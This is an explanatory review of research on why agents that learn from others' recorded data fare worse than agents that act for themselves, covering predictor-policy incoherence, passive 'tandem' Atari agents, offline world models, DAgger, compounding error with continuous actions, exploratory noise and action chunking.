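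The failure labels were essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a language model's own text to the data for its next round of training will confirm the model's delusions. The text becomes useful when it comes with outside information, such as an observed result or an expert's correction.

Ortega and colleagues state that conditioning on past actions causes no delusion unless there is a hidden common cause, and that the effect should be negligible where the observations quickly reveal what the expert knew. The balancing robot's controller reacted only to the recorded tilt, so a model of it would avoid this error, though the lack of coverage would still be a problem.

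### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur when nothing about the world is hidden. It affects a common way of turning a predictive model into an agent, which is to train the model on many players' games and then use it to predict the actions that appear in winning games.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond always wins if they choose diamonds in the other two rounds, and always loses otherwise. The best plan is to choose three diamonds.

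The training data come from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. One-third of the winners therefore started with a diamond and two-thirds with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. But every winner who started with a diamond went on to choose two more, so the model would do the same and be certain to win. It still tends to avoid starting with a diamond because its first choice reflects how often random players win from that start.

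Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes it as confusing the action that leads to success if the players in the data make the later choices with the action that leads to success if the model makes them. Imitating winners teaches an agent the first action when it needs the second, so the agent is overcautious and avoids plans that require several good moves in a row.

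Retraining the model on its own winning games closes the gap. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond start. Over four rounds, its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and the chance of winning rises from 67% to 94%. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy for finite problems of fixed length, provided that the original model gives every action some probability. If no recorded player had ever chosen a diamond, retraining would never lead the model to choose one.

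They also trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to win against a random opponent. With a draw counted as half a win, its average score when moving first was 0.71, and this rose to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. However, the measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. The theory guarantees a fall only in the long run, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the experiment can't show that lower incoherence caused the better play. Karwowski and Douglas later refined the measure and tested it on 140 small random problems, where rewards did rise as incoherence fell over four rounds of retraining. They solved these problems, which had at most 122 states each, with tables rather than neural networks.

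### Separating self-caused from external change

Animals also have to distinguish what they do from what happens to them. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the sensory system, which can then account for the sensations that the movement will cause. Ortega and colleagues compare this mechanism to treating an action as an intervention, and mention the hypothesis that it explains why people can't tickle themselves.

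*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) recounts a classic experiment with flies. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns its body to compensate for the apparent motion. It doesn't do this when it turns of its own accord in a stationary cylinder, although its eyes receive much the same image. But if the experimenters rotate the fly's head by 180 degrees, its own movements produce the opposite of the expected image, and it overcompensates and starts to spin.

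An artificial agent usually observes only the total change, with its own effects and external ones mixed together. Wilkins and Stathis separate them by including "do nothing" among the possible actions. A neural network f learns to predict the total change from the current observation x and the action a. Then

external change = f(x, nothing)

self-caused change = f(x, a) − f(x, nothing)

On a simulated cart balancing a pole, the method separated the effect of a push from the effect of gravity. In the video game Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, the self-caused part of the image was the chicken and the external part was the traffic. In a simulated 3D scene, the agent turned one way while the platform under it turned the other, so the two effects partly cancelled. The network still recovered both. Wilkins and Stathis present these results as graphs and sample images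 without accuracy scores, so it is hard to judge how precise the separation is.

Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning*, argued against using inaction as a baseline, because doing nothing also has effects. For example, an agent that stands still while an enemy approaches may be killed. Wilkins and Stathis reply that this effect belongs to the environment by definition. The disagreement hardly matters for prediction, since the network forecasts the result of standing still either way. It would matter to anyone using the split between the agent's effects and the environment's to decide what the agent was responsible for.

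The method doesn't solve the problem of the two boxes, because it assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and its result. Suppose the network trains on the expert's games, plus some in which nobody opens a box. It will predict a prize for opening a box and no prize for leaving both shut. The difference between the two predictions is the whole prize, so the answer is again 1 instead of 1/2.

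### Tests on language models and robots

Douglas and colleagues note that the methods for turning a language model into an assistant already include training on its own outputs, which should reduce both self-delusion and incoherence. The size of the reduction is unclear. Direct tests are scarce, and a search of work from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured either failure in a large language model or a robot. As a next step, Karwowski and Douglas propose training sequence models on a game such as chess, where researchers could compute the correct answers exactly.

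*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem similar to self-delusion but distinct from it. The paper examines 3,194 decisions by the language model gpt-oss-20b in a text maze with a key and a locked door, and compares the model's moves with estimates of what it represented about the maze. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway. Self-delusion could not arise here because the prompt showed the whole maze and none of the model's earlier moves. A test of self-delusion would need a model trained on demonstrators who knew something missing from its input, and a prompt that included the model's own past actions.

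*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studies a much smaller system, a network with 192 internal units that predicts a few wave-like signals and can push one of them. Ye trained the network to represent whether it was currently acting, then removed that part of the training signal. The network's internal state still correctly indicated whether it was acting in 94.9% of cases, compared with 53.9% for a control network in which random noise with similar statistics replaced the actions. Ye concludes that a network retains such information only when it helps with prediction. The experiment involves neither an expert nor hidden knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the network would avoid the mistake with the boxes.

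## Two game-playing agents that learn from one stream of data

In the two-box game, the model failed because the record left out something the expert knew. Even when nothing is hidden from either learner, two learners can receive the same experience and end up with different abilities because only one of them chose the actions.

A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein made this idea famous. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how they raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled the other, which was kept from walking, so both saw much the same scene. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart,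 but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so.

In a follow-up, kittens walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. They later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other, so riding had not simply made them reluctant to move. However, other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. One team gave the riding kittens toy cars to watch, or let them drive a cart by lifting their heads, and these kittens passed the test without having walked. The team concluded that attention mattered and that walking probably didn't. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) reply in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they were not entirely passive.

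Froese and Ortiz-Garin also identify a flaw in a later version with pairs of mice on trackballs. The passive mouse saw a display that followed the other mouse's steps, but its own legs could move differently. It therefore lost both its control over what it saw and the regular connection between movement and sight. In software, an experimenter can separate these two losses by giving a passive learner an exact copy of another learner's experience, including the actions.

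### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski and colleagues did this with agents that play Atari games. They named the set-up after the tandem bicycle, on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers.

The agents use Double DQN, a standard method that learns a value function. The value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent's policy is "greedy", meaning it takes the action with the highest value. While gathering data, it sometimes takes a random action instead.

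A table with a value for every possible screen would be too large to store, so a neural network computes the values instead, an approach called function approximation. Experience with one screen can then improve the estimates for similar screens, but correcting one value also shifts others, including the values of actions that rarely appear in the data.

Each recorded step consists of a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

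r + γ × Q̄(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that currently looks best in s′, γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. The target is therefore partly an estimate itself. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it allows an error about s′ to spread back to s.

Ostrovski and colleagues gave two such networks the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active agent played for 200 million steps, and a buffer stored the most recent million. Both networks trained on the same batches from this buffer, in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests, which added nothing to the training data.

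The experiment covered 57 games, and the passive agent usually did much worse. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had reported a similar gap in 2019. The active agent had learned from the same data, so the data were good enough, and the passive agent's network was just as capable of representing a good policy. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations, averaged across the games. Some of these differences must have been harmless, because it often doesn't matter which button a player presses. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent typically took, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the error grew during training.

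### Identical targets

Bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause, because a network that learns from its own overestimates can make them larger. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by computing the passive agent's targets from the active agent's network. Both networks then trained on the same situations, actions and targets in the same order, so the passive agent's own errors could no longer affect its targets.

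The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned effectively only in the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

In another variant, the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent had not taken. This shrank the gap far more than the identical targets had, which covered only the recorded actions, and it closed the gap in some games. The gap therefore came mostly from missing information about the actions not taken, although supplying that information did not close it in every game.

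### A copy that forgets how to play

The two agents in these experiments started from different weights, so perhaps the active agent's data suited its own network better. The "forked tandem" experiment removes this difference. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally for part of the run, then made an exact copy. They froze the original, which kept playing but stopped learning, and trained the copy on the original's games.

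When the copy was made, it already played well, and the data were on-policy, meaning they came from the same policy that the copy would follow. The copy only had to keep playing that well, but its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

A variant froze the buffer instead of the player, so the copy trained on a fixed set of a million steps. The agent had still been learning when it recorded these steps, so they came from many successive versions of it. The copy's performance again collapsed, but more slowly, so a limited record from many slightly different policies was more useful than an unlimited supply from one.

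In the most informative variant, the copy used ordinary supervised learning, without bootstrapping, to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded action. Its predictions on the frozen agent's games became accurate, but when it used them to choose actions, its play collapsed just as badly. A network that started this training from random weights also learned to predict well but never played better than chance. As with the balancing robot's wrong model, accurate predictions under the old policy did not guarantee accurate predictions under a new one.

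This also shows why on-policy data can be the wrong standard for a policy that is still changing. Once an update changes which action has the highest value, the copy follows a new policy, and the frozen agent's games no longer show how that policy behaves. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the data must overlap with the behaviour of the policy that training will produce.

### How errors about rare actions become bad play

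None of the obstacles from the earlier cases applies here. Both agents see the same screen, so there is no confounder, and the game responds to both in the same way. The active agent's random presses also give every action some chance of appearing in the record, though that may not be enough.

Suppose a game has six actions and the active agent picks one at random 1% of the time. In a million steps, it takes its preferred action about 992,000 times and each of the five alternatives about 1,700 times, spread over every situation in the game. The network has to generalise to the combinations of situation and action that it hasn't seen.

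Suppose the preferred action is worth 10 and each of the five alternatives is worth 8. The network estimates the preferred action correctly, but its estimates for the alternatives have independent, bell-curve errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each alternative then has a 16% chance of looking better than the preferred action, and there is a 58% chance that at least one does. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it favors actions whose values are overestimated. An agent can therefore play badly even when its values show no overall inflation, as happened with the identical targets.

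Like any online learner, the active agent corrects its overestimate of a button's value by pressing that button. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the agent has to press the underrated button by chance. The passive agent presses its overrated button only in tests, so its training data include the disappointing result only if the active agent happens to press the same button in a similar situation. A wrong press also changes what happens next in the game, so the passive agent can soon reach screens that the active agent rarely saw, where the passive agent's estimates are likely to be even worse.

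If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when the record contains more of the neglected actions, and extra training on the same record should not help. Most of the further experiments fit:

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Active agent presses random buttons more often | Substantially smaller |
| Game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one | Little change |
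| Passive agent draws on a larger buffer of past steps | Somewhat smaller, mostly because the decline is slower |
| Passive agent trains more on each batch | Larger |
| Both agents use a better optimiser | Little change |
| 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data come from its own play | Substantially smaller |
| Half of its data come from its own play | None |
| Passive agent trains only its last layer and shares the rest | None |

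The changes in the first two rows both add randomness, but only the first makes the agent try different actions in a given situation. In the last row, the passive agent used the active agent's network up to the final layer, so it had much less freedom to generalise in its own way.

The strongest evidence for the value of acting is that a small share of its own games made a large difference to the passive agent. This is presumably because those games contain exactly the actions that the agent currently overrates. The experiment did not measure the smallest useful amount, or compare these games with an equal number of deliberately varied games by another player.

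### Is every fixed record unstable?

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture much more broadly that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". They limit this claim to training that continues indefinitely without strong constraints or helpful built-in assumptions. This exempts many conservative offline methods, which discourage actions that are rare in the data.

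The exceptions suggest that the copy's collapse depends partly on how narrow the frozen agent's behaviour is, not only on its being frozen. The passive agent did well in Pong, where errors about rare actions matter less because there are only three actions and a wrong move often does no lasting harm. More random play by the active agent also helped, both in the original experiment and after copying.

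The choice of algorithm also affects how well a passive agent learns. Ostrovski and colleagues tried a passive agent that used QR-DQN, which estimates a range of possible returns for each action rather than only the average. It matched the active agent in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but did worse or became unstable in Pong and Seaquest. QR-DQN is therefore not a general fix, but the Breakout result is some evidence against the claim that a passive agent learns poorly from almost any fixed data.

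The evidence on network size is less clear. The main text reports that wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper ones a larger gap, and suggests that wider networks face less pressure to generalise to rare actions. The appendix, which extends these experiments to more tasks, reports the opposite for both width and depth. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the results on width are weak evidence for or against the conjecture.

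The biggest challenge comes from Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, who reported strong offline results on Atari in 2020 using data from an agent's entire training run. Ostrovski and colleagues put that record at 200 million transitions, compared with one million in their own buffer, and suspect that its size explains the difference in results. The record is also more varied, because it includes the agent's early, clumsy play and thousands of intermediate policies. When Ostrovski and colleagues enlarged their own buffer, the passive agent still eventually fell well behind, but they did not extend this test to the full 200 million, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

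Together, the experiments show that this kind of agent often fails on data from a narrow range of mostly greedy policies, but they don't show that a fixed record has to be narrow. The paper notes that enough data can remove the extrapolation errors entirely if the agent uses exact tables instead of neural networks.

### The same comparison with world models

A value function depends on a task and on how the agent will play later. A world model predicts only what happens next, and the game's dynamics are the same whichever policy is acting, so one might expect training on another agent's data to harm a world model less.

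Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy entirely on the model's predictions. They used 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple video games. Some tasks appeared twice, once with camera images and once with direct measurements such as joint positions. An active agent learned each task over a million steps. A tandem agent then trained on the same batches in the same order, starting from different weights. A third agent, the full-record agent, drew its own random batches from the active agent's whole record, which was available to it from the start.

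Both offline agents, especially the tandem agent, generally did worse than the active agent. However, the full-record agent solved Space Invaders and learned it faster than the active agent, and in several other tasks it improved faster at first, probably because it could study successful episodes immediately.

The clearest failure came in a small maze, where only the active agent managed to move a ball from one corner to the opposite one. Chen and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted the recorded visits to each cell on an agent's final path. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the full-record agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The offline agents had moved into places that the record hardly covered, where their world models made larger errors. At one point, the full-record agent's model produced an image of the ball near the goal when the ball was still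 far away.

In the maze, however, the offline agents started heading in the wrong direction before they reached unfamiliar places, while they were still in well-recorded cells and their models' errors were small. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the earlier policy training. A policy that practises inside a world model can come to rely on places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. When the active agent does this, it goes to those places, and the new data correct the model. An offline agent can keep practising against the same mistake. In several tasks that the researchers examined more closely, the offline agents generally predicted high rewards for episodes that went badly.

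To find out how much of the gap came from the world model, the researchers gave the tandem agent the active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policies differed. The gap almost vanished in a task where a one-legged robot hops, but remained large in one where a four-legged robot runs. A good world model therefore helps another policy in some tasks, but a model that is accurate in the states one policy visits may still give a different policy wrong predictions.

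### Exploration data and a little interaction

Chen and colleagues split the active agent's record in half and treated the later, more successful half as expert data. Full-record agents trained only on this half generally did worse than agents trained on an equally large sample from the whole record. The maze was unusual because the active agent solved it so early that the second half was mostly repetition. There, training on the first half alone eventually gave better results than training on the sample from the whole record.

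The researchers then changed how the active agent collected its data. They trained several models to predict what would happen next and rewarded the agent for reaching situations where the predictions differed. A separate policy learned the actual task from the resulting data. With this data, the tandem agent usually performed about as well as the active agent, and the full-record agent generally did better. In some tasks, the full-record agent matched an ordinary active agent that had pursued the task from the start.

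In difficult tasks, such as getting the four-legged robot to run or a robot arm to pick up and place an object, much of the exploration was irrelevant, and agents trained on purely exploratory data did far worse than agents trained on task data. Combining the exploration reward with the task reward worked better, but the best balance varied by task, and someone planning a dataset would not know it in advance. Equal weights suited the running robot, while the maze and the robot arm did best with 90% of the weight on exploration.

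The other remedy was to let the full-record agent act occasionally and add the results to its data. Chen and colleagues tried additions equal to 1%, 10% and 50% of the original record. With 10%, the agent generally matched the active agent's performance. With 1%, its scores fluctuated widely in some tasks and sometimes fell below those of an agent that had collected nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance rose after each small addition, then declined as the model overfitted to the unchanged data. They also suspect that a few unusual episodes may disturb the model but be too few to correct it.

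An adaptive version collected data only when the agent seemed to have reached unfamiliar situations. Every 5,000 steps, it compared the world model's error on the agent's own test episodes with the model's error on the existing record. If the first error was more than 1.35 times the second, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. On average, this added 5.67% to the record and worked about as well as adding a fixed 10%. The additions ranged from nothing in two tasks to about 20% in one where a simulated arm had to reach a small target.

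The 5.67% excludes the steps the agent takes to decide when to collect data. Each check used four test episodes, and a million-step run had 200 checks. In the maze, where episodes last 500 steps, the checks add about 400,000 steps. These are easy to run in a simulator, but a real robot would have to perform them. Chen and colleagues note that checking less often would reduce the number of extra steps, and they leave a test that needs no acting to future work.

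## An imitator that drifts away from its demonstrations

The passive Atari agents failed because they overrated actions that were rare in the record. An imitator avoids this error because it learns which action an expert would take in each situation, without estimating the value of any action. But it learns only from situations that the expert reached, and its own small mistakes take it to others.

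*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed this with Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. The track floated in space, so a kart that left the road fell off, and the game put it back in the middle. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the learner only had to steer. A human expert provided the correct joystick position for each game image. The learner received the same images, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and set the steering five times a second using a weighted sum of their colour values.

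One lap gave about 1,000 examples. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls. Ross and colleagues explain that these laps were nearly all alike, so extra ones taught the learner little about how to recover from a mistake.

### Letting the learner drive

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to copy the expert's steering.
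2. The new policy drives, and the expert says how they would have steered in each situation it reaches.
3. The researchers add these situations and answers to all the earlier data.
4. They train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of training data. The policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15, or about 50 minutes of driving. An earlier method, SMILe, also had the expert label situations that the learner reached, but its final policy chose at random among the policies from all rounds. After 20 rounds it still fell off about twice per lap, partly because some of those policies were bad.

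Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its demonstrations contained no examples of standing right next to one. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's policies learned to get free and travelled an average of 2,980 units on levels about 4,250 units long. Some of the remaining gap may come from the planner's access to the game's internal state, which the learned policies could not see.

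The learner's own data can be repetitive too. In the early rounds, many of the new examples showed Mario stuck in the same place. Letting the planner take some of the actions in these rounds freed him and made the data more varied, which raised the average distance slightly, to 3,030.

Drift matters less when the learner's outputs have little effect on its later inputs. In a third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter and used its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when it was trained with the correct previous letter always supplied, and 85.5% when it was trained with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stayed the same.

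### From one mistake to many

Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step episode and never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 37 steps off course over the episode. An imitator that makes mistakes just as often but recovers in a single step spends an average of about 1 step off course.

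Longer episodes widen the gap between the two imitators. With a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, the imitator that never recovers spends an average of about 4.9 steps off course in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in one of 200, nearly four times as many. For the imitator that recovers at once, the average only doubles, from 0.1 steps to 0.2.

Two bounds express this difference. Let T be the number of steps and J the total cost of an episode, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the expert in situations from the expert's own episodes. Then

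J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

This bound holds because the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can ruin at most T steps. Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the performance gap between imitator and demonstrator does grow with the square of T, so no better bound holds in general.

The second bound replaces one factor of T with a number u:

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

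Here ε is the rate of disagreement in situations that the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. In the racing game, the rule that puts a fallen kart back on the road probably helps to keep u small. But if the imitator knocks a cup off the table and nobody can put it back, u may be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

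After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger produces at least one policy that meets the second bound, apart from a constant. The simplest version of this theorem assumes unlimited driving in each round and a training loss that is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The training loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex. The ε in the theorem is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve across all the situations collected. If a weighted sum of pixels can't express what the expert does in an awkward position, more rounds won't remove the resulting error.

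DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in every situation the learner reaches. Robots can instead learn from their own attempts by reinforcement learning, if something scores the results. Many researchers have since studied how well an imitator can perform when it learns from demonstrations alone.

### When actions are continuous

Both bounds depend on how often the imitator disagrees with the expert. This makes sense when the actions are button presses. But a motor force can take any value in a range, and an imitator will almost never match the expert's force exactly. The rate of disagreement is then close to 1, which makes the bounds useless.

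Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured how far the imitator's actions were from the expert's. They studied systems that seem to tolerate errors, because the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The systems and experts are also smooth and free of randomness. Even so, in some of these problems the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. For common kinds of policy, the imitator's error when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error that a good method can achieve on the demonstrations, until it reaches a cap. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130.

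The proof relies on pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The pair below comes from setting the construction's free parameter to 0.4. The state is two numbers, x and y, and the expert chooses two actions, u and v.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
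| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, so their records are identical, with x staying at zero and y shrinking to a fifth of its size at each step.

An imitator can learn u = −0.6y from either record, but neither shows what to do when x is not zero. Suppose it chooses u = kx − 0.6y. The next x is then (1.4 + k)x in system A and (−0.9 + k)x in system B. The best compromise is k = −0.25, which multiplies x by 1.15 in system A and by −1.15 in system B. Any other k makes x grow faster in at least one of them. Even with k = −0.25, a deviation of 0.001 in x grows to about 1 within 50 steps.

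Copying an expert can make a stable system unstable. When nobody acts in system A, a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. The expert's −0.6y term cancels that pull. This is safe for the expert, who also corrects x directly, but the imitator copies the cancellation without the correction.

In the full construction, the first deviation comes from demonstrations that start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated function that the imitator can learn only approximately. The expert lands exactly on x = 0, but the imitator lands slightly to one side.

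This is a failure of coverage, as in the balancing robot's record, which has only one push for each tilt. Outside knowledge would help here too. Simchowitz and colleagues note that an imitator given the system's equations could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable, although finding a good one might take a lot of computation.

### Which policies the theorems cover

The 1.05ᴴ result applies to every training method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost, as long as the resulting policy is what Simchowitz and colleagues call "simple". A simple policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and any randomness in it has the same distribution in every state.

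They also prove a weaker result for a broader class of smooth policies, whose randomness may vary from state to state. Either the error of these policies grows exponentially, or extra demonstrations reduce it more slowly than they reduce the error on the demonstrations. This result uses an error measure that gives extra weight to rare, large failures.

Some systems are unstable when nobody acts, as the balancing robot was with its motor off. For these, the theorem holds for any policy, including one that is random, changes abruptly or uses its whole history. Whatever the method, there is a system in the family on which its error grows at least in proportion to 2ᴴ, up to a cap. The proof requires systems with enough state variables, for example 43 for an episode of 100 steps. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it rules out a method that works for every unstable system of this kind,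 but a particular method may still do well on a particular robot.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their stable systems and found that as an ordinary imitator trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Engineers who test a driving model only on recorded traffic could miss the same problem. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy in the comparison, because the system recovers when left alone. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than the ordinary imitator, and better still when they carried out several actions before observing the system again. Neither diffusion nor carrying out several actions at a time produces policies that are "simple" in the paper's sense.

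Ordinary imitation works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. In the example above, one demonstration that reached x = 0.1 with y = 0 would distinguish the systems, because expert A would choose u = −0.14 and expert B would choose u = 0.09. More generally, if two smooth policies nearly agree throughout a small region, they must also respond to changes in the state in nearly the same way. The imitator then corrects small deviations much as the expert does.

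The theorem requires the expert's states to have a smooth probability density that extends in every direction. The expert must also be able to recover from disturbances, both policies must be smooth, and the imitator must already have a low error on the demonstrations. The imitator's error once deployed is then at most roughly proportional to the number of steps, even if the system is unstable without control. However, skilled experts tend to produce narrow data because they correct deviations early.

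### Adding noise to the demonstrations

One way to spread out the data is to disturb the expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The expert chooses an action, and a computer adds a small random amount to it before the robot carries it out. The dataset contains the action the expert intended, and the next recorded action shows how the expert corrects the disturbance.

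This noise is meant to show how the expert responds to a deviation, whereas the balancing robot's probe showed how the robot responds to a push. Recording the noisy action would only teach the imitator to copy the noise.

The noise doesn't have to move the robot in every possible direction, so the data need not be persistently exciting. The imitator's mistakes will act through the same motors as the noise, so the noise produces the kinds of deviation those mistakes would cause. If the motors can't push the robot in some direction, the imitator needs no examples of recovering from a push in that direction.

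Zhang and colleagues prove that noise can prevent exponential growth in error, even in systems that are unstable when nobody acts. This doesn't contradict the 2ᴴ result, which assumes that the expert acts undisturbed. The proof assumes that the expert recovers from small disturbances and that both the expert and the system respond smoothly. A robot hand that makes and breaks contact with objects fits the smoothness assumption less well.

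The team running the robot should also leave some demonstrations free of noise. In a nonlinear system, random pushes in opposite directions don't cancel exactly, so the noisy demonstrations drift away from the expert's usual path. Zhang and colleagues construct two experts that an imitator can distinguish from a single clean demonstration. If the imitator sees only noisy demonstrations, its error is very likely to stay above a minimum that depends on the size of the noise, unless it has an enormous number of demonstrations.

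In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running animal, large enough noise improved imitation about as much as more elaborate methods that return to the expert after each round of training. In a humanoid simulation, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger, which did worse when poor early policies led the expert to label unhelpful situations. With noise, the team can also collect all the data before the learner acts, and needs only a rough estimate of how large the learner's mistakes will be.

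### Committing to several actions at once

In action chunking, a common technique in robot learning, the policy observes the situation, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before it observes again. Systems A and B show how ignoring new observations can help, even though it sounds like a disadvantage.

Suppose the robot is in system A but the imitator has learned to behave as if it were in system B. If the imitator reacts at every step, x grows by a factor of 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 each time, so a deviation becomes about 17 million times larger in 20 steps. Suppose instead that it observes once, with y at zero, and plans all 20 steps. In system B, the first action would bring x to zero, so the imitator plans no further corrections. That first push is wrong for system A, but system A's natural stability then reduces the deviation, and after 20 steps x is about 38% of its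 original size. With a plan of only 10 steps, the system has too little time to recover, and x ends at 1.85 times its original size.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this under two conditions. The system must be stable when nobody acts, and the learned policy must be one that would stabilise the system it implicitly models, even if that model is wrong. If the chunks are also long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the episode lasts. Predicting many actions but carrying out only the first doesn't give this protection, because the policy still reacts at every step.

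Many robot arms plausibly meet the stability condition, because the policy only chooses where the hand should go and a fast built-in controller moves it there. But if the system is unstable, chunking only gives deviations more time to grow.

Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm, using 100 demonstrations and policies that could observe the full state. Executing slightly more actions between observations greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions the policy learned to predict mattered less.

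### Another explanation for chunking

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that chunking helps mainly because human demonstrators use memory. Suppose a person pauses for ten frames before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two frames can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may keep waiting until time runs out. If it commits to a sequence of actions that covers the whole pause, it will move on. This is a mild form of hidden expert knowledge, because much of what the policy lacks is in earlier frames that it doesn't use.

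To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and inserting a gear. Each policy predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many it carried out before observing again. When the demonstrations came from humans, an intermediate number worked best. When they came from automated experts that used only information available to the policy, carrying out one action at a time worked best. The researchers then made the automated expert for the table leg pause and make repeated attempts at alignment, and an intermediate number was best again.

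Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the automated expert without memory, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that scarce data may also explain Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang, which came from 100 demonstrations. Another possible explanation is that the expert in that experiment succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding its failures could have made the remaining demonstrations depend on more than the current state.

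If chunking helped mainly by limiting compounding error, noise in the demonstrations should reduce the need for it. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the simulated table-leg task, using the automated expert with memory. They varied the size of the noise by a factor of 16 and the share of clean demonstrations from 60% to 90%. Some settings raised the success rate, but the researchers found "no clear evidence" that noise made shorter stretches between observations preferable.

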